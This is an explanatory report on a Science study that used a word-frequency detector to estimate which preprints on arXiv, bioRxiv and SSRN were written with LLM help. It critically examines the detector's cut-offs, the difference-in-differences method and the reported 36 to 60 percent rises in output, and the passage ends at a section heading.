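# The Cornell and Berkeley study of AI use, scientific output and paper quality

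## What did the study report?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, published in Science in December 2025, is a study of how scientific papers changed once researchers began to write them with artificial intelligence. The six researchers, who work at Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley, collected about 2.1 million papers that scientists had posted online. They used a statistical detector to estimate which ones an AI system had helped to write, and compared scientists who seemed to use such systems with scientists who did not. They reported a large rise in the number of papers, and found that elaborate prose, which used to go with stronger work, no longer indicated stronger work in papers written with AI.

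The AI systems in the study are large language models (LLMs), programs that can write and rewrite prose after training on large amounts of text. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in late 2022. A scientist can paste in a rough paragraph and get back fluent academic English within seconds. The six authors acknowledged that LLMs can also help with ideas, code and data analysis, but thought the largest effect up to then had probably been on writing.

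### Preprints, peer review and the count of papers

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editors normally send it for peer review, in which a few other experts in the field judge whether the work is sound and worth publishing. Many computer science conferences also use a version of this process. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) calls peer review the gold standard of scientific review but also says it is in crisis.

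Many scientists post their papers on a public server before peer review. These papers are called preprints, and anyone can read them. Preprints are convenient for a study of this kind because they record what scientists write, and whether a preprint later appears in a journal roughly indicates what other experts thought of it.

The Science study draws on three preprint servers, each the largest in its area. arXiv, founded in 1991, holds papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several neighbouring fields, including economics. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory set up bioRxiv in 2013 for biology and the life sciences. The Social Science Research Network (SSRN), founded in 1994, hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The study does not cover researchers who never post preprints.

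The number of preprints a scientist posts matters partly because careers depend on it. According to The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, institutions judge researchers by what is easy to measure: publication counts, grant funding and citations. A tool that lets researchers finish four papers in the time of three is therefore useful to them even if the fourth paper wasn't worth writing. Dzieza (2026), in *AI research papers are getting better*, quotes the information scientist Vincent Larivière, who thinks that treating publication counts as productivity has drawn researchers towards small problems that are sure to yield something publishable. The same caution applies to the Science study, where "productivity" means only the number of preprints an author posts in a month.

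Every additional paper also takes up other people's time. arXiv does not run peer review, but volunteer moderators oversee submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled over the first eight years, then again in the next two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a stopgap limit on how often any one person can submit papers, but it still received about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

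Journal editors and reviewers have a harder job than moderators because they must decide which papers are good. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the study's six authors, told the American Institute of Chemical Engineers in an interview that evaluators now have more articles to get through, including weaker ones that "look really good on the outside" (*LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*).

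### Authors, dates and data

Four of the authors are at Cornell. Keigo Kusumegi and Xinyu Yang, doctoral students in information science and computer science, contributed equally. Yian Yin is an assistant professor of information science. Paul Ginsparg, a professor of physics and of information science, founded arXiv. De Vaan and the sixth author, Toby Stuart, work at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. Cornell's press release, *AI gives scientists a boost* (2025), presents the study as the work of Yin's group, while AIChE names de Vaan as the leader.

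Science published the four-page paper as a policy article on 18 December 2025, with most of the method in a long supplement. Yin posted the author version by Kusumegi and colleagues on arXiv on 19 January 2026, which is why some accounts date the study to that month. The findings are the same in both, though the wording differs in places.

The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints, dated from January 2018 to June 2024, and then removed many of them.

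| Server | Preprints collected | Preprints kept | What the authors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 859,000 | Papers in five AI-related categories |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 221,000 | Nothing |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 394,000 | Papers that came to SSRN through journals |

Both exclusions are sensible. Research on AI was growing very fast for unrelated reasons, and including it could have made that growth look like an effect of writing tools. On SSRN, Kusumegi and colleagues noticed a surge of papers from outside the social sciences, which they attributed to the server's partnerships with journals such as The Lancet. About 1.47 million preprints remain after these exclusions, roughly 70 percent of the headline number.

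The authors used two further datasets to answer narrower questions. The first consists of 28,000 peer review reports on 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR makes its reviews public even for papers it rejects, which is rare. Each report includes a rating from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept), so the authors could use reviewers' judgments directly. For the preprints, they knew only whether a paper had been published by June 2024. A preprint with no published version may have failed peer review, or its authors may never have sent it to a journal.

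The other dataset contains 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, taken from the server's internal web logs. It covers only one server and the first 25 weeks of 2023, a period the researchers chose because Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search tool with a built-in LLM, that February. They started from 598 million records and kept those that showed which website had sent the reader and which paper the reader had opened. To see whether scientists' reference lists also changed, they linked the preprints to 101.6 million citations.

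### The findings and the headlines

From these data Kusumegi and colleagues drew three findings.

- After their first paper with detectable signs of LLM use, authors posted more preprints relative to similar authors with no such papers, by an estimated 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN.
- In papers without signs of LLM use, more complex writing (longer sentences and longer words) went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and in papers with such signs it went with a lower chance.
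- After the release of Bing Chat, readers who reached arXiv through Bing shifted towards books and towards newer, less cited papers, relative to readers who came from Google, and authors who took up LLMs began to cite more books and more recent work.

Most people learned of these results through simplified press reports. An early local report, *AI floods science with more papers* (2025), credited the Cornell Chronicle and said that scientists using LLMs posted "up to 50% more papers". That understates the range, because the estimates for two of the three servers are above 50 percent. Estimates for groups of authors run from 23.7 percent, for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who post on arXiv, to 89.3 percent, for those with Asian names at Asian institutions who post on bioRxiv. Cornell's own release, *AI gives scientists a boost*, correctly gives the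 increase as "about one-third" for arXiv and "more than 50%" for the other two servers.

The second finding was reported less precisely than the first. It concerns the relation between prose and publication within each group. Among papers that show signs of LLM use, those with dense abstracts full of long words are less likely to have reached a journal than those with plain abstracts. The reverse is true among papers without such signs. This doesn't show whether LLM-assisted papers as a whole do worse than the rest. Min's Euronews article, *Scientists are publishing more than ever with AI*, opens by stating that many AI-written papers are "less likely to pass peer review", which a reader would take to mean that they do. The article gives the narrower result further down.

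AIChE made a different error when it stated that complexity "no longer correlated" with publication after LLMs arrived. In the paper, the two still correlate for LLM-assisted manuscripts, but with the opposite sign. The comparison is also between two sets of papers from the same period, 2023 onwards, not between science before and after ChatGPT.

The authors are partly to blame for the stronger versions of their findings. Their abstract on arXiv describes an influx of manuscripts that are "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming", and they write that their results confirm that complex LLM prose often disguises weak science. Those are claims about the quality of research, but they measured publication and, at ICLR, reviewers' scores.

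### Cause and effect, and the end of the data

Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim to have shown that LLMs caused the increase in papers. They write in the author version, "We do not provide causal identification", meaning that their method cannot separate the effect of the tool from other differences between the scientists who adopted it and those who did not. Scientists choose whether and when to use an LLM. A researcher with three half-finished manuscripts has more reason to try an LLM than a colleague with none, and would have posted more papers in the following months even without it.

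The version in Science is milder on this point. Kusumegi and colleagues write there that a causal reading needs assumptions that are "difficult to satisfy", and they call the three output figures "estimated coefficients" where the author version has "effect sizes". Yet in both versions they write that LLM use "accelerates" manuscript output, and this causal verb probably helps explain why journalists came away with a causal story. Cornell's release is clearer. According to it, the findings are based solely on observations, and the researchers hope to run an experiment that randomly assigns access to an LLM.

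The size of the increase is also disputed. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the study's method of dating a scientist's first use of an LLM can produce an apparent rise even where there is none. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) maintain in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the association is real and positive. They add that they are not claiming a specific magnitude, so anyone who quotes "36 to 60 percent" as a measured effect of AI is claiming more than they do.

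The study's data end in June 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and of research agents, which can search the literature, run analyses and draft a report with little supervision. The authors acknowledged this limitation. They expected later systems to have far larger effects, and they left open whether the patterns they found would grow, change or reverse. The data also don't cover the second doubling of arXiv's submissions, from September 2024 to September 2026.

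Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI-generated text in 29 percent of the science and engineering dissertations that US doctoral students filed in 2026, and in none from before 2023. AI tools can also do more than write prose. Scientific American reported that a system called the AI Scientist produced a mediocre paper without human involvement, and that the paper passed peer review for a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. But the same scientists often asked ChatGPT what they should investigate next, and a detector trained on the wording of abstracts could not detect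 that kind of help.

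## How did the researchers decide which papers were written with AI?

Scientists rarely say when an LLM has helped them write. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed using one. The Cornell and Berkeley researchers therefore had to infer LLM use from the text. They adapted a statistical detector that Liang's group had developed and ran it on abstracts, the short summaries at the top of papers. It gives each abstract an alpha score between 0 and 1, which estimates the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or rewrote. A preprint posted after December 2022 with a score above 0.1 counts as LLM-assisted, and all its authors count as LLM users from then on.

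### From word counts to a score

LLMs use some words more often than scientists do, and others less often. To measure these differences, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew 2,000 random abstracts from each server for each month from January to October 2022, or 20,000 per server. These abstracts predate ChatGPT, so the researchers could assume that people had written them. They then had GPT-3.5, a model from the family behind the early ChatGPT, rewrite each one. Each rewrite describes the same research as its original, so differences in wording between the two sets come mostly from the LLM, not the topic.

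For every word t they calculated two numbers: pₜ, the share of human sentences that contain the word, and qₜ, the share of rewritten sentences that contain it. From these follows the probability of any new sentence s, if a human wrote it:

P(s) = (product of pₜ for all words in s) × (product of 1 − pₜ for all words not in s)

Q(s), the probability of the sentence if the LLM wrote it, has the same form with qₜ in place of pₜ. A word's absence also counts as evidence, though it is usually weak. The calculation assumes that words occur independently, which is false for real prose but keeps the arithmetic manageable.

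The last step treats the abstract as a mixture, in which a share α of the sentences comes from the LLM and the rest from a human. The alpha score is the value of α between 0 and 1 at which this sum over the abstract's sentences s₁, s₂, … is largest:

Σ log[(1 − α) · P(sᵢ) + α · Q(sᵢ)]

The estimate is the mixture that makes the actual abstract most probable. A toy example with three words and invented frequencies shows how this works.

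| Word | Human sentences with the word (invented) | Rewritten sentences with the word (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| crucial | 1% | 8% |
| enhance | 2% | 10% |
| show | 20% | 10% |

Suppose an abstract has five sentences, of which one contains "crucial", two contain "show", and two contain none of the three words. For the sentence with "crucial", P is 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.0078 and Q is 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0648, so the sentence is 8.3 times as probable if the LLM wrote it. By the same arithmetic, each sentence with "show" is 0.43 times as probable, and each of the other two is 0.96 times as probable.

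Compared with a fully human abstract (α = 0), these five sentences are 1.5 times as probable at α = 0.1, 2.3 times at α = 0.47 and 1.4 times at α = 1. The probability peaks at α = 0.47, so that is the alpha score. If the author changes "crucial" to "important", which is not on the list, every sentence becomes more probable as human writing than as AI writing, and the score drops to 0. The real word lists are far longer, so changing one word matters much less, but the estimate is still rough because a real abstract has only a handful of sentences.

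### Where to draw the line

Kusumegi and colleagues plotted the scores of preprints from 2023 and 2024 and saw two humps, one close to 0 and another spread over higher values. They set the cut-off at 0.1, roughly one standard deviation below the average of the upper hump. (The same reasoning gave 0.15 for the ICLR conference papers.) To check the cut-off, they compared these scores with those from 2022. Scores below about 0.1 had become rarer and scores above it more common, as one would expect if 0.1 roughly separates human from LLM-assisted abstracts.

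This cut-off is reasonable, but the comparison only shows where the increase begins, not how many of the abstracts just above 0.1 are entirely human. The authors acknowledge that there is no widely accepted standard for choosing a cut-off, since the scores don't follow any of the usual statistical curves. A firmer answer would require a large set of real abstracts whose authors had recorded how they wrote them, which the study didn't have. The cut-off is also low. One sentence from an LLM in an eight-sentence abstract would be a share of 0.125, so a paper can count as LLM-assisted with less than one sentence of LLM text.

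The choice affects the size of the headline result. The supplement gives the estimated increase in output at several cut-offs:

| Cut-off | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37.1% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| 0.1 (used in the study) | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 29.7% | 33.0% | 53.2% |
| 0.5 | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |

The estimates stay positive throughout, but the one for bioRxiv falls by more than two thirds. Kusumegi and colleagues think that a strict cut-off misses light users of LLMs, who then end up in the comparison group or are counted as adopters too late. To support this, they reran the analysis without authors whose papers fell in the ambiguous range between 0.1 and 0.5, and the estimates rose above the originals, to 37.5, 63.7 and 71.9 percent. Renault and colleagues instead attribute the decline to first-detection timing, the rule that dates an author's adoption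 by their first flagged paper.

### Agreement with other detectors

The researchers had no set of abstracts for which they knew whether AI had been used, so they could only compare their scores with other imperfect measures. They ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on a sample of about 21,000 arXiv papers. They also trained a second detector, called the Biber method, which combines many features of language instead of counting single words. In two further checks, they rebuilt their word lists using other LLMs to do the rewriting, and they scored introductions instead of abstracts. The table gives each measure's correlation with the original alpha score, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

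| Alternative measure | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.64 | – | – |
| Biber method | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Alpha with an older GPT-3.5 model | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Alpha with Llama 2, a model from Meta | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Alpha from introductions | 0.59 | 0.45 | – |

The result for GPTZero is the most reassuring, because GPTZero works very differently from a word count. Papers with an alpha above 0.1 were also 12 times as likely as the others to get a GPTZero probability above one half. Still, a correlation of 0.64 means each measure accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in the other.

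Alpha agrees only weakly with the Biber method, and hardly at all on bioRxiv. The researchers say this is because the Biber method flags only the most heavily AI-written text. When they tested it on artificial abstracts that mixed human and LLM sentences in known proportions, it did miss those with fewer LLM sentences. But GPTZero missed them too, and it agrees with alpha twice as well on bioRxiv, so this can't fully explain the weak agreement.

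I would expect the reruns with other LLMs to agree more closely than they do.

With the same method and the same abstracts, changing only the rewriting model produces scores that correlate at only 0.53 to 0.58. Both replacement models also required a new cut-off of 0.3. The score depends on which LLM produced the comparison text, so an alpha of 0.1 does not literally mean that AI wrote one sentence in ten.

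The result also depends on the instructions given to the LLM that produced the rewrites. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two earlier studies that used this kind of mixture method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated LLM use at 18 percent and 35 percent. According to Renault and colleagues, neither the prompt nor the exact set of rewrites used in the Science study is public, so they had to rebuild the detector with 20,000 rewrites of their own.

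Output still rose after an author's first flagged paper when Kusumegi and colleagues used each of the alternative measures, so the increase is unlikely to be an artifact of one word list. These checks are weaker evidence for the timing rule, because they all kept it.

### Whole collections and single papers

Liang and colleagues designed the method to estimate what share of the sentences in a whole collection came from LLMs, not to classify individual papers. They describe detecting LLM text in individual documents as an unresolved problem. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, explains that it estimates a share directly, instead of classifying documents and counting them, because LLM detectors perform inconsistently.

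The method works well for whole collections of papers. Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures of human and LLM-modified sentences in which the LLM-modified share ranged from 0 to 25 percent, and their estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. They then applied it to 1.1 million papers and estimated that, by September 2024, LLMs had modified 22.5 percent of sentences in computer science abstracts but only 7.7 percent in mathematics. For November 2022, when the true share should have been close to zero, the estimates were between 2.4 and 3.4 percent in the four groups they list. An error of that size hardly matters next to 22.5 percent, and one can subtract it.

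Each of those accuracy tests used 30,000 sentences, but an abstract has perhaps eight, and the Science study had to classify every paper individually. It used these classifications to decide when each author began to use an LLM, and to divide papers into two groups for the analysis of writing and publication. Random mistakes would mostly make the difference between the groups look smaller. Mistakes that are more common among some authors than others are worse, because they can make a difference appear where there is none.

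Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, found mistakes of this second kind. They built a word list from journal abstracts across all fields and countries, much as the Science study did for each server, and applied it to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The average alpha was 0.044. By field, it was below 0.01 in mathematics and the physical sciences but 0.17 in economics and management. By country, it was about 0.09 for the United States and almost zero for Russia. Some groups of scientists already wrote more like an LLM than others did. When Wu and Yao made a separate list for each combination of country and field, most of these differences disappeared.

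Kusumegi and colleagues made a separate list for each server, so a law professor on SSRN is not compared with a physicist. This removes part of the problem, but economists and mathematicians on arXiv still share a list. Wu and Yao's figures are estimates for groups, so they don't show how many individual papers would wrongly pass 0.1, but they do suggest that the error rate varies by field and country.

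### What an abstract leaves out

Most papers have several authors, and even a perfect reading of the abstract wouldn't reveal which of them used the LLM. The study counts them all as adopters. To test whether this matters, the researchers collected 53,428 bioRxiv papers with statements of who did what, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 to extract the names of those who had done the writing. In a team of ten, an average of 5.76 people had worked on the writing. The increase in output looked much the same when the researchers counted only these people as adopters, although this still leaves several people per paper who might have used the LLM.

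Other sections of a paper may contain LLM text when the abstract does not. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 31 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 show signs of LLM use, compared with 52 percent of full papers. If the preprint servers are similar, a detector that covers only abstracts misses a large minority of the papers written with LLMs, and the supposed non-users in the Science study include many users. But Kusumegi and colleagues found lower alpha scores in introductions than in abstracts, and took this to mean that LLM use is easier to detect in abstracts. Part of this difference in scores may be older than LLMs. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that words typical of LLMs are about twice as common in abstracts as in the rest of a paper, and that this ratio has barely changed since 2015.

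The detector misses LLM help with ideas, code or data analysis unless the LLM also wrote part of the abstract. Light corrections hardly register either. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread abstracts, their estimates rose by only about one percentage point. Kusumegi and colleagues also concede that they almost certainly miss authors who heavily edit LLM output. The study's "adopters" are therefore people named on a paper whose abstract contains recognisably LLM-like prose, a narrower group than scientists who use AI.

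### Words that come and go

Editing has become more of a problem since researchers learned which words suggest an LLM was used. Much of that knowledge comes from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025). They adapted the idea of excess deaths from Covid research, projecting each word's earlier frequency forward to 2024 and comparing the projection with the word's actual frequency in published papers. This method didn't require artificial rewrites.

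An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), reports that "delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that LLMs had processed at least 4.5 percent of abstracts. The true share must be higher, because many LLM-edited abstracts don't contain the word. Kobak and colleagues combined many such words to arrive at a minimum of 13.5 percent for biomedical abstracts in 2024, and up to 40 percent for some groups of papers. Holzwarth and colleagues later refined the method to estimate the actual share rather than a minimum. Their estimate for full biomedical papers in December 2025 is 89 percent.

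The words that suggest AI use keep changing. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 words across 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then dropped. The best known of these is "delve", which was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports similar figures for abstracts in journals published by MDPI, where "delve" fell from 0.3 percent of abstracts in 2024 to 0.1 percent in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9 to 11.6 percent.

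Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline of "delve" to newer models and growing public awareness of AI prose. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) argues that awareness is the likelier cause, at least for the start of the decline. The best-known LLM words began to appear less often in arXiv abstracts in April 2024, and it considers this too early for new models to be the cause. If that is right, some scientists were already removing these words while still using LLMs.

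This problem probably had a limited effect on the Science study, because its data end in June 2024 and its detector uses many words at once. The same word lists would work less well on papers from 2026, because LLMs have changed and people's writing may have changed too. Holzwarth and colleagues note that some people now avoid words associated with LLMs while others pick them up without noticing, and that it is unclear which effect is stronger.

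## How did the researchers arrive at increases of 36 to 60 percent?

Because the detector labels papers and the headline figures describe authors' output, Kusumegi and colleagues counted the preprints each author posted per month. They then compared the change in output around an author's first LLM-assisted paper with the change among authors who never had one. The estimated increases amount to less than one extra paper per author per year.

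### The authors in the sample

The researchers selected authors who posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, and counted their preprints in each of the 30 months from January 2022 to June 2024. Only papers posted after December 2022 can count as LLM-assisted, so nobody could become an adopter in the first 12 months. The four-preprint rule leaves out people who began posting recently, including most of those who started a doctorate in 2021 or later, so Kusumegi and colleagues describe their results as estimates for "incumbent scientists".

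Counting papers per author also requires knowing which papers belong to the same person. On arXiv, the researchers treated each combination of first name, last name and suffix as one author. But about a quarter of arXiv's author records give only initials for the first name, so the papers of two physicists who both sign as J. Wang are counted as one person's work. As a check, the researchers kept only authors with full names and used the author identifiers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. They still found an increase on arXiv, but it was smaller. They suspect that OpenAlex also treats some different people as the same author.

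It isn't entirely clear how many authors the study followed. The caption of the figure with the main results gives 168,553, made up of 109,965 on arXiv, 43,218 on bioRxiv and 15,370 on SSRN. The supplement's description of the same data gives 505,350, with 302,474 of them on arXiv, and doesn't explain the difference. The estimates are probably based on the smaller count, because Renault and colleagues, who worked with the study's replication files, put the arXiv panel at about 100,000 authors, close to the caption's 109,965.

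The researchers assumed that authors who adopted an LLM kept using it. They compared these adopters with authors who had no LLM-assisted paper by June 2024. Since the non-adopters had no adoption date, the researchers gave each a random one between January 2023 and June 2024, so that every author had a period before and after their date.

The Science article calls the comparison group "similar non-adopters", but the supplement describes no step that matches adopters to non-adopters by field, country or earlier output. The four-preprint rule is what the two groups have in common. The definitions also make the groups differ, because an author who posted in 2022 and then gave up research can't have an LLM-assisted paper and so always counts as a non-adopter.

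### Comparing two changes

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that imitates an experiment without random assignment. In its simplest form, it needs two groups and two periods.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopters averaged 2.0 preprints a year before adoption and 2.2 after it, while non-adopters went from 2.0 to 1.6 around their random dates. Difference-in-differences compares these changes. Adopters gained 0.2 preprints a year and non-adopters lost 0.4, a difference of 0.6. If adopters would otherwise have declined like non-adopters, they would have posted 1.6 a year, so their actual 2.2 is 37.5 percent higher. Looking at adopters alone would give a rise of only 10 percent, and comparing the groups only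 in the later period would ignore any differences that existed from the start.

The arXiv estimate of 36.2 percent is therefore an increase relative to non-adopters, not the average adopter's increase over their own earlier output. Part of it can come from a decline among non-adopters. Some decline is likely because the researchers selected people who were active in 2018 to 2021, and some of them will since have left research or moved on to other work.

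The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that output in the two groups would have changed in the same way without LLMs. The groups may start at different levels, but nothing other than the LLM may change one group's output more than the other's. Data from before adoption can make this assumption more or less believable but can't prove it, since nobody observes what adopters would have done without an LLM.

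### Eighteen starting dates

Real adoption dates are spread over 18 months, which complicates the two-period comparison. A simple regression on everyone at once may use people who adopted in January 2023 as a comparison group for people who adopted in October, even though the first group had already been using LLMs for months. If LLMs keep raising output over time, the resulting estimate is wrong.

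The researchers avoided this by stacking. They grouped the January 2023 adopters with the non-adopters randomly assigned the same date, and treated them as one small study. They did the same for each later month, then combined the datasets to estimate a single result. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes each of these small studies as a sub-experiment with "clean" controls, which stay untreated throughout the period under study. Authors with no LLM-assisted paper by June 2024 meet that condition, provided the detector didn't miss any.

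Even with stacking, earlier adopters contribute more data after adoption than later ones. Someone who adopted in January 2023 contributes 17 later months, someone who adopted in May 2024 contributes one, and the June 2024 adopters contribute none. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* uses a version of stacking that includes only groups with data for the whole period around adoption, so the mix of people stays the same from month to month. In the Science study the mix has to change, and the estimates for more than a year after adoption come entirely from people who adopted in the first half of 2023. They may well have been unusually keen on the technology.

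### The model

To estimate the difference, the researchers used a regression that gives every author and every month its own baseline. The author effect is an author's usual output, so the model compares a physicist who posts ten papers a year with her own record and doesn't attribute her usual output to LLMs. The month effect accounts for anything that changes everyone's output in a given month, such as holidays or the general growth of preprints. When Renault and colleagues rebuilt the analysis, they used separate month effects for each group of adopters and its controls.

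The regression also includes many months in which an author posted nothing, since the average arXiv author in the sample posted 2.38 preprints in 2022, or about one every five months. The percentage change from zero to one paper is undefined, and so is the logarithm of zero, which rules out the usual way of estimating percentage changes. A common workaround is to add one to each count before taking the logarithm. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, showed that results from such workarounds can't be read as percentages, because they depend on the units of measurement. They discuss several alternatives, including Poisson regression, which models the average count and works with zeros.

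This is the type of regression Kusumegi and colleagues used. In its standard form, their model is:

log(expected preprints of author i in month t) = αᵢ + λₜ + βₖ + γ · Adopterᵢ · Afterᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the author effect and λₜ is the month effect. The term βₖ captures changes that adopters and non-adopters share k months from their event date. Adopterᵢ is 1 for adopters and 0 for non-adopters, and Afterᵢₜ is 1 in the months after the event date. The last term is therefore zero except for adopters after adoption, and γ measures how much their output exceeds what the other terms predict.

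The researchers estimated the model in two ways. The version above has a single γ for the whole period after adoption and produces the three headline figures. It leaves out the month of adoption, because adopters post at least one paper in that month by definition. The other version, an event study, has a separate γ for each month before and after adoption, measured against the month just before adoption. The article plots these monthly estimates from 12 months before adoption to about a year and a half after.

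An event study can show whether adopters' output was already growing faster than non-adopters' before the adoption date. If it was, either the groups were on different trends or the date is wrong. Kusumegi and colleagues report no such early divergence with the main detector's usual settings. With the Biber method, the alternative detector that flags only heavy LLM use, they saw signs of a jump before the adoption date on bioRxiv and SSRN. They took this to mean that the Biber method misses people's first, lighter use of LLMs and dates their adoption too late. That is plausible, but a burst of output that began before LLM use would produce the same pattern.

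Because γ is on a logarithmic scale, the percentage increase has to be calculated as e^γ − 1. A γ of 0.10 means an increase of 10.5 percent, and the difference between γ and the percentage increase grows for larger values. Kusumegi and colleagues don't say whether they made this conversion. Their supplement lists the arXiv result as 0.362, and the Science article gives 36.2 percent as an "estimated coefficient". If 0.362 is γ itself, the increase would be 43.6 percent, and the figures for bioRxiv and SSRN would become 69.7 and 81.8 percent. Renault and colleagues got an average of 0.36 for arXiv before conversion when they reconstructed the analysis, which fits this reading. But they had to rebuild the detector and averaged monthly estimates, so the match could be a coincidence.

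Whichever reading is right, the percentage describes a change in average output, which Chen and Roth point out isn't the same as the average of individual changes. If one author goes from ten papers to fifteen and another stays at one, average output rises by 45 percent, while the individual increases are 50 percent and zero. Prolific authors therefore strongly influence the result. A step from zero papers to one counts the same as a step from one to two, which Chen and Roth consider reasonable for publication counts, where a zero is often a matter of timing.

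### From percentages to papers

The supplement also reports a linear version of the analysis, which estimates the number of additional papers directly. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that preprint counts aren't normally distributed, and they prefer the Poisson model, but the linear results are easier to picture. The table compares them with the average output of all authors in the sample in 2022. The fourth column divides the second by the third.

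| Server | Extra preprints per year | Average preprints in 2022 | Extra as share of average | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.83 | 2.38 | 35% | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | 0.66 | 1.65 | 40% | 52.9% |
| SSRN | 0.55 | 1.83 | 30% | 59.8% |

An extra 0.83 preprints a year is one more paper every 14 or 15 months. On SSRN, the increase is one more every 22 months. The shares in the fourth column are lower than the headline estimates on all three servers, only slightly on arXiv but by about half on SSRN. SSRN has the largest increase in percent but the smallest in papers, so the claim that social scientists gained the most from LLMs depends on the choice of statistical model.

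One reason the two sets of figures can differ is that they have different denominators. The headline percentage measures the extra papers against what adopters would have posted after adoption without an LLM, while the fourth column measures them against what the whole sample posted in 2022. In the invented example above, 0.6 extra papers are 37.5 percent of the expected 1.6 but only 30 percent of the original 2.0. If this fully explained the gap on SSRN, adopters would have posted about 0.92 preprints a year without LLMs, half the 2022 average. That seems too steep a fall, especially for people who were still posting papers.

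The models also make different assumptions about parallel trends. The linear model assumes that, without LLMs, both groups would have changed by the same number of papers, while the Poisson model assumes they would have changed by the same percentage. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), if one of these assumptions is true, the other generally isn't. Suppose non-adopters fall from 2.0 papers to 1.6 while adopters stay at 4.0. Under the linear model, adopters would have fallen by 0.4 papers to 3.6 without LLMs, so the estimated increase is 11 percent. Under the Poisson model, they would have fallen by 20 percent to 3.2, so the estimated increase is 25 percent.

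A pattern like this could explain why the Poisson estimates are higher. But Kusumegi and colleagues give only one average for each server, not separate averages for adopters and non-adopters, so we can't tell how much of the gap it explains. Theory doesn't settle which model to trust either. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) notes that theory often gives no reason to expect parallel trends in one form and not the other. The choice makes little difference for arXiv, but for SSRN I would put more weight on "about half a paper a year" than on "60 percent".

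### Does the increase depend on what counts as a paper?

The researchers excluded five AI categories from the arXiv sample: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation and language, and information retrieval. Putting them back raised the estimate from 36.2 to 47.6 percent, which supports the decision to exclude them, since it produced the more cautious estimate. The researchers also tried two other definitions of an AI field, one from earlier research and one based on which categories often share papers, and the results changed little.

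Co-authorship is a more serious complication. The main analysis gives every author full credit for each paper, so scientists could appear more productive simply by joining more teams. To test this, Kusumegi and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. In another test, they counted only papers on which the scientist was first or last author, the positions that usually go to those most responsible for the work. The increase was similar in both tests, so longer author lists are unlikely to explain it.

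Another test changed who counts as an adopter. The researchers included only people who were first or last author on their first LLM-assisted paper, since those authors are more likely to have led the writing. On bioRxiv, where many papers state who did what, 84 percent of first and last authors had a leading role in the writing, compared with 20 percent of the others. The estimates again changed little.

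The most informative of these checks may be the one on fields where papers most often have a single author. When a paper has only one author, any LLM use the detector finds must be that person's. The estimated increase for these fields was 25.1 percent, well below the figure for any of the three servers. Kusumegi and colleagues call this qualitatively consistent with their main result, and it is still a sizeable increase. But the lower figure could mean that LLMs help less in these fields or that wrongly labelled co-authors inflate the estimates elsewhere.

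### Differences between fields and authors

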